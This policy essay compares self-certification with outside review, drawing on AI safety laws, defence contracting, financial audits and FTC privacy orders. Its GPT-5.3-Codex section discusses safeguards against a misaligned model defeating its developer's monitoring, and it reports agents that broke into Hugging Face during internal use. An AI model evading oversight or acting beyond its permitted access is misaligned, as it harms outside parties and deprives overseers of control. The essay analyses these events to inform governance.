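New York's law follows the same pattern. Developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. They must also describe their use of outside assessors, but Schwab points out that a box-ticking consultant satisfies the law as well as a rigorous evaluator does. Developers don't have to send an assessor's findings to the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so it has no enforcement record yet.

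Schwab also objects that punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks rewards those that promise little. There is already some evidence of this in California. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the new law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI similarly presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, and describes its better-known Preparedness Framework as covering practices that can go beyond legal requirements. The Attorney General may therefore be unable to enforce the promises that outsiders know best.

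### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity. It had no definitive proof that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the release violated OpenAI's framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

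The argument concerns one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes, during "large-scale internal deployment", and lists no further condition. According to the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, such a model could defeat OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI takes this to mean that the safeguard is required only if the model also has long-range autonomy, while its critics think the safeguard applies without that condition.

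The wording favours the critics, though OpenAI's reading is not absurd, because a safeguard normally addresses the risk listed beside it, and that risk depends on autonomy. Even *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, hedged with "probably" when it listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High rating. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. The Midas Project replied that the company should have done so before the release.

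OpenAI's reading still requires evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the company admits it has no robust test for this. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one set from Irregular, the outside security company. But OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its simulated networks, and CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

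If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI fell short by its own account, because it was monitoring internal use only after the fact and wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. Whether it also broke the law depends on which document was its legal framework in February. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is undated and does not tie any specific misalignment safeguard to a cyber rating. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

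Outsiders found the discrepancy within days because OpenAI had published both its rule and its account of what it did. But as Gallagher notes, no independent body could decide before the model shipped whether OpenAI had followed its rule. External review is one remedy. A cheaper one would be to require a developer to publish any disputed reading of its framework before release and let a regulator reject that reading.

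A similar question came up in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the internal research model appeared to meet the Critical threshold. The safeguards disputed in February were for internal use, and the July breach began during internal use. Because the models were different, this does not prove that the missing safeguards would have stopped the breach, but it suggests that the February dispute was about more than wording.

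### Self-assessed security in defence contracting

American defence contractors have certified their own cybersecurity for years, under conditions that look favourable to self-certification. The standard lists specific controls, and since November 2020 contractors have had to post a score for their compliance in a government database. Scores run from −203 to 110, which means every control is in place. The score that one contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself can be compared directly with an outsider's. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, admitted the following facts in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025).

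| Date | Who produced the score | Score | In the government database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP | 104 | Yes |
| July 2022 | Outside consultant | −142 | No |
| June 2023 | Third party | 57 | Yes |
| October 2023 | Third party | 82 | Yes |
| May 2024 | Third party | 110 | Yes |

The first two scores are 246 points apart on a scale of 313. The consultant found that the company had fully implemented only about 22% of the controls. The lack of some of the others could have led to serious exploitation of its network or the theft of defence information. The scores are 18 months apart, but MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from 2018 to February 2023.

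The consultant reported the low score to MORSECORP, which left its score of 104 in the database for almost eleven more months. A whistleblower, Kevin Berich, sued in January 2023 under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment. The government served a subpoena in March, and the company corrected its score in June. It later paid $4.6 million to settle, of which Berich received 18.5%, or about $850,000. The Department of Justice alleged that the company had known it was not complying. In the settlement, the company admitted the facts about its security and scores but did not admit fraud.

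An outside reviewer found the problem here, but the government still had the wrong score. A law that requires external review but lets the developer keep the result private could fail in the same way. The case also suggests how valuable insiders are, and how much more the False Claims Act offers them than SB 53, which protects employees who report but gives them no share of any penalty. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first False Claims Act settlement over a contractor's failure to update its own score after receiving a lower one from an outside reviewer. One whistleblower case is not enough to estimate how many other scores are wrong.

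In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying required controls, including multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sorts contracts by the sensitivity of their information. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Many of those with more sensitive information need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years, and government assessors handle the highest level. At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

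The first phase of the schedule the department adopted in 2025 began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase begins on 10 November 2026 and extends outside certification to more new contracts. Two further phases follow in 2027 and 2028. CMMC keeps self-certification where a mistake would do limited damage, and it still requires the executive's signature when an outsider has checked the work.

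### When auditors check what managers certify

Financial reporting offers the closest thing to an experiment on self-certification. Under Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of companies listed in the United States must assess their internal controls every year, meaning the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to examine the same controls and give a separate opinion. The smallest companies, originally those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, never had to comply with Section 404(b), and Congress made their exemption permanent in 2010.

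Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, studied what the exemption saved and what it cost between 2007 and 2014. No auditor had given an opinion on the exempt companies' controls, so the researchers had to estimate how many companies reporting sound controls probably had serious weaknesses. They estimated that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees. They also estimated that companies that failed to find or repair their weaknesses earned $719 million less than they otherwise would have, and that the missing disclosures delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

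The lost earnings alone are almost twice the fees saved. The $935 million should not be added to the lost earnings, because a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves losses from one group of investors to another, and part of the fall would reflect the lower earnings. The fees also understate the saving, because they leave out the time a company's own staff would spend on the audit. Companies did not receive the exemption at random, either. Exempt companies are smaller than those that auditors review, and they may differ in ways that a statistical model cannot fully correct for.

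Applying the result to AI requires even more caution. Exempt companies' accounts are still audited every year, so the study measures the loss from removing one outside check while another remains. A developer that certifies its own cyber safeguards may face no outside check at all, which makes the case for review stronger in AI. But reviewers of AI safeguards lack the agreed standards and long experience that auditors have with financial controls. The study supports the modest conclusion that managers can sincerely report that their controls work and still miss faults that cost more than the review would have.

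### Where self-certification does better

A company can certify a model on the day it finishes testing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it also published its account of the model, in which it disclosed the six jailbreaks and admitted that its framework was unclear. An external review regime takes much longer to build. CMMC's second phase is planned to start seven years after the inspector general's findings, while AISI estimates the doubling time of cyber capability in months. Even if a legislature requires external review, developers will be certifying themselves for some time while it trains and accredits reviewers.

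Developers also know more about their systems than any reviewer could learn in a few weeks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, sees SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to write good ones. But developers are also under the most pressure to find their systems safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding such capabilities could have forced it to slow down. He does not believe that Anthropic gave in to the pressure, but an outsider reading the company's certificate could not have known whether it had.

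The simplest advantage of self-certification is its low cost, which matters most to small developers. SB 53 requires developers with up to $500 million in yearly revenue to publish only basic information about each frontier model, without a framework or summaries of risk assessments. A legislature could also require them to sign a statement about their cyber safeguards. This would add little expense and could begin at once, because developers would not have to wait for scarce reviewers. But the section 404 study, which found that managers' own assessments missed costly weaknesses, also looked at small companies. Random checks would address this risk while preserving most of the saving. If a regulator sent reviewers to a random fifth of small developers each year, the rest would pay nothing for review that year, but all would have to sign knowing that they might be checked.

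## Accountability programmes in privacy law

A company that collects personal data also holds nearly all the evidence of how it treats that data. Privacy regulators have therefore long faced the same problem that a developer's certificate poses in AI. Their main answer is accountability, which requires companies to comply with the law and be able to show a regulator how they do so.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) first set out the accountability principle in its 1980 privacy guidelines. A single sentence made whoever controls personal data accountable for following the other principles, and it did not mention programmes, records or inspections. Canada's federal privacy law later put accountability first among its ten principles, and in 2012 three Canadian privacy commissioners explained what they expected companies to have in place.

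*Getting Accountability Right with a Privacy Management Program*, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wrote with the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia, first recommends that senior managers back the programme, appoint a privacy officer and report to the board. The company then needs controls: an inventory of the personal data it holds, written policies, risk assessments, training, a plan for breaches, and contracts that bind outside firms handling its data. Each year, the privacy officer should plan how to check that the programme still works. A governance programme for an AI developer would have much the same parts. The commissioners suggested third-party verification only for some larger companies, and allowed either internal or external audits of high-risk processes. Their guidance is therefore a precedent for expecting companies to have a programme, but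 a weak precedent for requiring outside review of it.

The OECD added a similar programme to its guidelines in 2013 and said companies should be ready to demonstrate it to a regulator on request. Europe went further by proposing to require companies to document all their processing of personal data. *CANADA—The new paradigm* (2012), from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers, compared this proposal with the Canadian guidance. A revised version of the proposal became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

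| GDPR articles | What the company must or may do | What a regulator can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) and 24 | Must comply, be able to demonstrate it, and keep its measures up to date | Policies, their revisions, and evidence that staff follow them |
| 35 | Must assess the impact before starting work likely to put people at high risk | The assessment, its date, and the safeguards chosen |
| 37 to 39 | Must appoint a data protection officer if it monitors people or handles sensitive data on a large scale | The officer's advice and reports to top management |
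| 40 and 41 | May join an approved code of conduct, which an accredited body monitors | The monitoring body's findings |
| 42 and 43 | May seek certification from an accredited body or a regulator, for up to three years | The certificate and the reasons for granting it |

The only outside private checks in the table are optional, and a certificate does not change the company's own legal responsibility. Regulators can also fine a certifier that neglects its duties up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits rise to €20 million and 4% for a company that cannot demonstrate compliance with the basic principles.

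The data protection officer is partly independent of the company. The company is not allowed to tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it, but it chooses and pays the officer, who may be an employee. The closest thing to a check before release is consultation with the regulator. Article 36 of the GDPR requires this before the company starts processing personal data if an impact assessment shows that a high risk would remain. The regulator then has up to eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can ban the processing.

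### What a regulator can ask a company to produce

Suppose a user complains that a fitness app passed her location to an analytics company. Under the Canadian guidance, an investigator could first check whether the app developer's inventory lists location data, where the developer keeps it, and why the developer collects it. The investigator could then check whether the developer completed a risk assessment for that feature before launch and whether the privacy officer took part. Training records would show whether the engineers had learned the relevant policy, and signed agreements would show whether they had agreed to follow it. The developer's contract with the analytics company should limit what that company may do with the data. Earlier complaints, and the record of who dealt with them, would show whether the developer already knew about the problem.

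The company wrote nearly all these documents, so none of them proves much alone. The investigator learns more by comparing them with each other and with the product. An assessment dated after launch cannot have shaped the design, and if the app collects location data that the inventory omits, the inventory is wrong. To check whether the documents are true, European regulators can also order a company to hand over information, carry out their own audits, and enter its premises.

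### Self-certification under Safe Harbor

European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the United States had no general privacy law. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, an American company could receive European data if it certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. According to *Safe Harbor Overview*, the department's own description, European countries would treat participants' data protection as adequate and would either waive prior approval of transfers or grant it automatically. No outsider had to examine a company's programme before it received these benefits.

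For *The US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2008) checked every entry on the public list in October 2008. He tested compliance only with the principle on enforcement and dispute resolution, which required companies to give consumers an independent way to pursue complaints.

| Entries left after each group of checks | Number |
|---|---|
| On the government's list | 1,597 |
| Current, relevant, and listed only once | 1,109 |
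| No broken or missing privacy policy, and no public policy that fails to mention Safe Harbor | 925 |
| No public policy that leaves out the dispute resolution provider | 646 |
| Provider affordable, in Connolly's judgement | 539 |
| Provider still operating, and claimed memberships genuine | 505 |
| Privacy policy open to the public | 354 |
| No misleading seals or claims of official certification | 348 |

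Only 31% of the 1,109 current members passed. Two of the tests are debatable. Connolly failed companies that chose arbitration services charging hundreds of dollars an hour, and companies that showed their policy only on request or behind a password. But even if every company removed at those two steps had passed all the other tests, only 606, or 55%, would have passed overall. His firm, Galexia, does privacy consulting and has argued for changes to Safe Harbor, so it had some reason to look for failures. However, anyone with the list and a web browser could have repeated most of the work.

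Self-certification failed here even though the claims were specific and public. Confirming that a privacy policy names a complaints service takes no technical expertise, but nobody was checking often enough. Connolly also found 206 organisations that claimed to be members when they were not, and more than half of the claims were over a year old. The department had recently issued an official mark for members' websites. Of the 26 organisations displaying it, only half met the basic requirements.

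Earlier warnings had little effect. The World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* describes two previous studies of Safe Harbor, both requested by the European Commission. The second, in 2004, found that fewer than half of participants posted policies reflecting all seven principles. The FTC could punish a company for breaking a published promise, but it was doubtful whether the agency could act against a company that had published none. Vague AI safety frameworks leave the same gap in enforcement.

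Connolly found no sign in 2008 that the authorities had acted on the false claims. The FTC settled with six companies in October 2009 and later included Safe Harbor charges in its cases against Google and Facebook. By 2013, Galexia found some improvement in compliance and enforcement, but still many false claims.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance, and did the same to its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. The current EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in place since July 2023, keeps yearly self-certification, backed by the FTC. A company must verify its claims each year, either through an outside review or through its own assessment signed by a responsible officer, and the Commerce Department has promised to make spot checks and search for false claims. Those checks answer some of Connolly's criticisms. In September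 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework from Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He appealed the following month to the Court of Justice, which has the final decision. The dispute is largely about surveillance and American oversight bodies, so its outcome will reveal little about whether the companies' certificates are true.

### TRUSTe and the reviews it missed

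TRUSTe was an American company that sold privacy certification. Businesses that met its standards could display its seals, including one for Safe Harbor, and TRUSTe promised to recheck them every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. It also covers misrepresentations of TRUSTe's corporate status, because the FTC alleged that the company had falsely presented itself as a non-profit.

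In its defence, TRUSTe said that it had missed fewer than 10% of the yearly reviews it was due to make, according to *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). If so, more than 10,000 reviews were due. The missed ones concerned clients with contracts lasting several years. Chris Babel, the chief executive, said that 90% of those clients had two-year contracts and so received a review every other year. This makes the failure smaller, but it also suggests that TRUSTe missed the reviews because it timed them to fit its sales contracts instead of its promise to the public.

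The payment comes to less than $200 for each missed review. If a review cost more than that, a certifier would have saved money by skipping it, even knowing that the FTC would find out. The damage to TRUSTe's reputation may have been a heavier penalty, since a certifier's business depends on being trusted.

The FTC's case concerned whether TRUSTe's reviews took place, so it is not evidence that the completed ones were careless. However, Connolly had already found signs of poor checking. He counted 26 organisations that held TRUSTe's Safe Harbor certification but were missing from the government's current list. TRUSTe could have found each of them by looking up a name. Some may have been clients whose reviews TRUSTe missed, in which case Connolly and the FTC were partly describing the same failure.

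### Binding corporate rules

Binding corporate rules are a single set of privacy rules that a multinational group writes for sending European data between its own companies. A data protection authority must approve the rules before the group can rely on them. Before that approval, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gives an opinion. The lead authority usually depends on where the group has its European headquarters, so the group cannot freely choose the most lenient reviewer, as it could among private certifiers.

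Article 47 of the GDPR requires binding corporate rules to be legally binding on every company in the group and to give individuals rights they can enforce. A group company in the EU must accept liability for breaches by members outside the EU, so that victims can sue a company in the EU. The rules must provide for audits, with the results going to the parent company's board and, on request, to the regulator.

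Regulators assess whether the rules are adequate before approving them, but the group itself usually arranges the later audits of whether its staff follow them. A regulator that approves the rules and never asks for an audit would know little more about daily practice than the Commerce Department knew about Safe Harbor members. Binding corporate rules have no well-known equivalent of Connolly's count, so their reputation for rigour rests more on the approval process than on measured compliance. They also cover only transfers within a group. For AI, they are a better model for approving a developer's safety framework than for checking the developer's conduct each year.

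### Three meanings of "worked"

Someone who claims that accountability has worked may mean that companies built programmes, that reviews found failures, or that people suffered less harm.

Companies did build programmes. A 1994 study of seven American companies found that few gave privacy any attention and none devoted significant resources to it. By the time Waldman wrote *Industry Unbound*, companies had spent millions of dollars and hired thousands of privacy professionals. His *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) reports that 47,164 people on LinkedIn listed upper or middle management jobs in privacy in December 2018, though he acknowledges that this is an imperfect measure. The growth began well before the GDPR, in the United States, which had no general accountability law, so such laws cannot have caused all of it.

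There is less evidence that reviews within these schemes found failures. Connolly found hundreds, but he worked outside Safe Harbor and had no power to correct them. The FTC exposed TRUSTe's failure to carry out some of its reviews. TRUSTe may have caught many problems in the thousands it did carry out, but neither the FTC's announcement nor the company's defence gives a number. The British data-protection regulator's work with ten AI developers is better evidence that inspection gets results, but the regulator is a government body.

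None of the studies described here measures whether accountability programmes reduced harm to people. Connolly counted missing policies and false claims, but a company with perfect documents can still violate people's privacy, and one with poor documents may avoid doing so by luck. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) gives examples of products that exposed people's data while the privacy profession was growing. Snapchat let recipients save images that users expected to disappear, and the first version of the game Pokémon Go gave its maker full access to players' Google accounts. These cases show that privacy officers did not prevent every failure, but not whether failures would have been more common without them. To find out, a researcher would need to compare similar companies with and without reviewed programmes. Counting reported breaches would not be enough, because a good programme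 may also detect and report more of them.

### Privacy officers and engineers describe different companies

The strongest evidence that programmes changed companies from within comes from *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, for which Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. The officers treated the law as a minimum and tried to meet what customers expected. They attributed this to the FTC, laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and pressure from campaigners and the press. The most successful officers had direct access to the chief executive and the board, and they made managers in each business unit responsible for privacy.

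Bamberger and Mulligan later extended their work to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They told Solove, a privacy law scholar, that they had also interviewed regulators, and engineers and others in the same firms. The publisher's summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, reports that companies in countries with more detailed rules, such as France and Spain, tended towards compliance processes instead of making privacy part of their daily practice. On this account, detailed rules can lead a company to produce documents without thinking about privacy.

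Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, Waldman interviewed nearly 80 technologists and 14 lawyers at private firms. He based the 2018 article on the lawyers and on those technologists who had worked in high technology. Many of the technologists equated privacy with giving users notice or with encryption. Few engineers remembered a one-to-one meeting with a lawyer or privacy professional about their designs. A company's leaders could therefore be sincere about a privacy policy that barely affected its products.

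Waldman's 2020 article is harsher. He attended industry conferences, interviewed privacy professionals, surveyed technology companies and their compliance vendors, and read trade journals. He concluded that training, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real protection. He draws on a theory that the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed from American workplace discrimination law. Under this theory, a vague law leaves compliance staff to decide what it requires, and they choose procedures that suit the company. As those procedures spread, judges and regulators come to accept them as proof of compliance, so companies end up defining the law meant to restrain them.

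A company carrying out an impact assessment under the GDPR must consider the risk to the people whose data it uses. But a lawyer who had worked at a large firm told Waldman that many of the programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A company that focuses on its own risks can complete an assessment on time without considering the risk to individuals, as the law intended it to. Waldman accepts, however, that the threat of a fine can persuade executives to start taking privacy seriously.

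Neither side used a representative sample. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers known for being good at their jobs, who also had reason to describe their work favourably. Waldman found about a third of his interviewees for the 2018 article through personal referrals, and people recruited this way tend to have similar views. He says his results do not apply to all technologists. For the later article he relied partly on vendors and their marketing. Vendors that sell software for producing compliance records will naturally describe compliance as a matter of records, regardless of how their customers use them.

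Both accounts can be right, because they mostly describe different people at different companies. Waldman also presented his 2018 findings as evidence that the officers' vision was not yet fully realised, and did not deny that they held it. His 2020 argument is harder to reconcile with the other account. The audits, training and assessments that he calls symbols are also things a serious programme needs, so calling them empty requires evidence that the company's products or conduct failed to match them. Interviews about how people think of privacy supply only part of that evidence.

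Bamberger and Mulligan want to preserve the flexibility of vague privacy law because it lets good privacy officers go beyond the rules, and they warn that reforms built around consent could crowd out that work. Waldman argues that the same flexibility lets companies settle for less. Who is right about a particular company depends largely on whether its privacy officer has real power and whether outsiders can tell when the officer is overruled. A reviewer of an AI developer should therefore interview the engineers as well as the executive responsible for the safety framework, and check whether a risk assessment changed the model or its safeguards.

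Evidence from both sides suggests that enforcement strengthens companies' privacy work. Some of the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied had their jobs because of FTC action against their employers. Waldman found that companies that had been through strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their designs. Few companies have had that experience, since the FTC averaged only about ten privacy cases a year by its own count, which Waldman cites.

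## Outside assessments under FTC privacy orders, and what carries over to AI

The FTC's strongest interventions in privacy are consent orders, which are settlements that bind a company to stated duties, with penalties for breach. The orders against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 each required a privacy programme and outside reviews of it for 20 years. This makes them the closest precedent in privacy law for compulsory review of an AI developer.

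Google's order followed the launch of its social network Buzz in 2010. The FTC alleged that the company had used deceptive tactics and broken its privacy promises. According to the FTC (2012), Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly shared it or made it public.

### How the orders worked

1. The company set up a written programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks in its new and existing products. The controls had to suit the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data.
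2. It hired an independent outsider, the assessor, to review the programme. Facebook's first review was due within 180 days and the rest every two years, according to EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is the campaign group whose complaint prompted the Google case.
3. The first report went to the FTC. Some orders let the company keep later reports unless the FTC asked for them, but it could always demand the documents behind a report.
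4. A company that broke its order faced a civil penalty of up to $16,000 per violation, as eWeek's *Facebook, FTC Settlement on User-Privacy Issues Approved* reported.

An order matters mainly because of the fourth step. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that a company accused of deceiving users almost never pays anything for a first offence if the users lost no money. Once the company is under an order, the Justice Department can seek penalties without proving that anyone was harmed.

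FTC officials expected the reviews to be demanding. Jim Kohm, of the agency's enforcement division, predicted that a review could take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said the FTC did not want an auditor who would "rubber stamp" a company's procedures.

### A favourable report on Facebook

Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). According to Firstpost's *Facebook's privacy practices were cleared by PwC*, one of PwC's reports, covering 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information.

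Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had meanwhile obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users through an outside developer's app. Firstpost says this happened during the period PwC reviewed, while EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report, says only that the report was written after the data was taken. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK* reports that Facebook learned of the problem in late 2015, within the review period.

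PwC could give a positive report despite the failure because of how it framed its conclusion. It based its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. Facebook's managers described their programme and wrote the criteria for judging it. PwC (2018) then tested the controls by inquiry, observation and inspection, which can mean interviewing staff, watching them work and reading documents.

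Suppose the managers assert that the company has a process for approving outside apps. An assessor can read the policy, interview the person in charge and look at some completed approvals, and find everything in order even while an approved app collects data that users thought they had restricted. The government later alleged that Facebook's settings had this kind of fault, appearing to limit sharing while still letting outside developers get the data. A review of whether staff followed the process might miss the fault because it lay in what the product allowed.

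If Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, PwC's opinion is harder to defend, because a known failure of that size is direct evidence about whether the controls worked. If Facebook had not told PwC, the review depended on the company volunteering the most damaging evidence.

### Assessments of what managers claim

Gray, who had worked at the FTC, found similar weaknesses in Google's reviews. The assessor checked seven points, including whether Google had a written programme, staff working on it and a process for assessing risks. The evidence included a published privacy policy, training for some employees and a form for managers to complete when a privacy problem arose. The public version of the 2012 report was 22 pages long, for a company whose products included search, email and video. A later report left out Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it.

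In a separate case, the FTC alleged that Google misled users of Apple's Safari browser during the period covered by the first Google report. The public text of the report does not mention this, but Gray could read only redacted copies, so the full version may mention it.

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had made the general criticism two years earlier. In the abstract of his article, which appears in PogoWasRight's *Hoofnagle on Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, he explains that the reviews test whether managers' claims are true, but that many people in policy mistake them for formal audits. To explain why regulators rely on monitoring, he contrasts France's €150,000 fine against Google in 2014 with the nine-figure sums he thinks would change a dominant company's behaviour, in the part of the abstract that opens Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*.

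Gray distinguishes assessors from auditors with an example borrowed from computer security. An assessor checks that an organisation has a strong password policy, while an auditor tries to open an account with a weak password.

The distinction is less clear in accounting. The reviews of Google and Facebook were attestations, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a statement by management. Gray herself classes attestation as a type of audit and says a sufficiently detailed one would look much like what people imagined. She also called her paper a work in progress and, according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, later worked for DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google.

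Her criticism of the criteria holds regardless of the label. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that a company under an order chose the standard for its own review and could change it from one review to the next, as Facebook did. The assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, and a written policy was often enough. The accounting profession already had a detailed set of privacy principles but only recommended them, and Google and Facebook used customised checklists instead.

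The FTC had some power to object to weak reviews. In 2017 it alleged that another company, Upromise, had broken its order partly by submitting reviews that were too narrow. Gray thought the agency could also have demanded better reports from Google and Facebook. Outside review gives a regulator little if its staff don't read the reports critically or send back the weak ones.

### The 2019 order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the 2012 order. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Gray had written 15 months earlier that people often exaggerated the prospect of massive penalties. The maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. If each of the 87 million people affected by Cambridge Analytica had counted as one, the maximum at $16,000 per violation would have been about $1.4 trillion. The settlement came to about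 $57 per affected person, though it also covered other allegations.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also changed the rules for the assessor. Facebook still chooses the assessor, but the FTC and a new privacy committee on Facebook's board must approve the choice. Facebook cannot remove the assessor without a majority vote of that committee. The assessor must give the FTC its working papers within ten days of a request and cannot withhold any by claiming they are trade secrets or legally privileged.

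The new rules on evidence address the criticism of PwC's reports most directly. The assessor may not base any finding mainly on what Facebook's managers say. It must identify gaps, list the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each conclusion, and explain why they are sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, so it could no longer lawfully leave out an incident like Cambridge Analytica. If outsiders misuse the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report the misuse to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming it.

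The board's privacy committee consists of directors independent of Facebook's management. It meets the assessor at least four times a year, partly without managers present. Removing a member over a good-faith privacy decision requires two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Facebook must also conduct its own privacy review before launching or changing any product, and the assessor receives a list of the resulting decisions every quarter.

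Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify each quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and each year that the company complies with the whole order. The FTC (2019) warned that a false certificate would expose him to personal civil and criminal penalties. However, he may rely solely on his own knowledge, certificates from subordinates and summaries of certain internal reports. This allows him to rely mainly on management's word, which the assessor may not do. He would probably not be punished if his subordinates had misled him.

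The order also uses self-certification for outside app developers. They certify each year that they follow Facebook's rules, and those that fail to do so lose access to data. Facebook must check them through scans, manual reviews and audits. Combining signed statements with checks is sensible here because there are too many apps for an outsider to examine each one.

### What the new assessor found

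A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC put the new order into effect. Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor, with the government's approval. Protiviti's first report, delivered on 1 July 2021, covered the six months from October 2020. Protiviti found that the main parts of the programme were in place but unevenly developed, and that "substantial additional work" was needed.

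The public knows about the report mainly from the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in May 2023. The number of gaps is blacked out, but the FTC described them in more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs in a supporting document. The gaps ranged across risk assessment, incident handling, staff training and the control of outside apps, the area at issue in the Cambridge Analytica affair. The FTC's own staff concluded that together they posed "substantial risks to the public".

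The FTC also alleged that Facebook had misled users about two products. Apps that people had stopped using could still receive their data, and coding errors let children on Messenger Kids talk to contacts their parents had not approved. The first problem ended in June 2020 and the second in July 2019, both before the period Protiviti reviewed, so they show that Facebook's earlier controls were weak but not that the new programme failed.

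The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta would also have to stop releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. A commentary on LexBlog objected that this would give a private assessor control over every launch on Facebook and Instagram.

According to Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023), Meta replied that the FTC had rushed out its proposal just before the assessor was due to report on two years of improvements. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the proposal, also objected that the FTC had relied on the first report in a series. This objection is partly fair, since a review six months into a new programme should find unfinished work. But the FTC had also acted slowly, as it had held that report for 22 months.

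The review found serious gaps in the programme. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, privacy campaigners treat those findings as proof that the 2020 order had been ineffective, but this mistakes a failure of the programme for a failure of the review.

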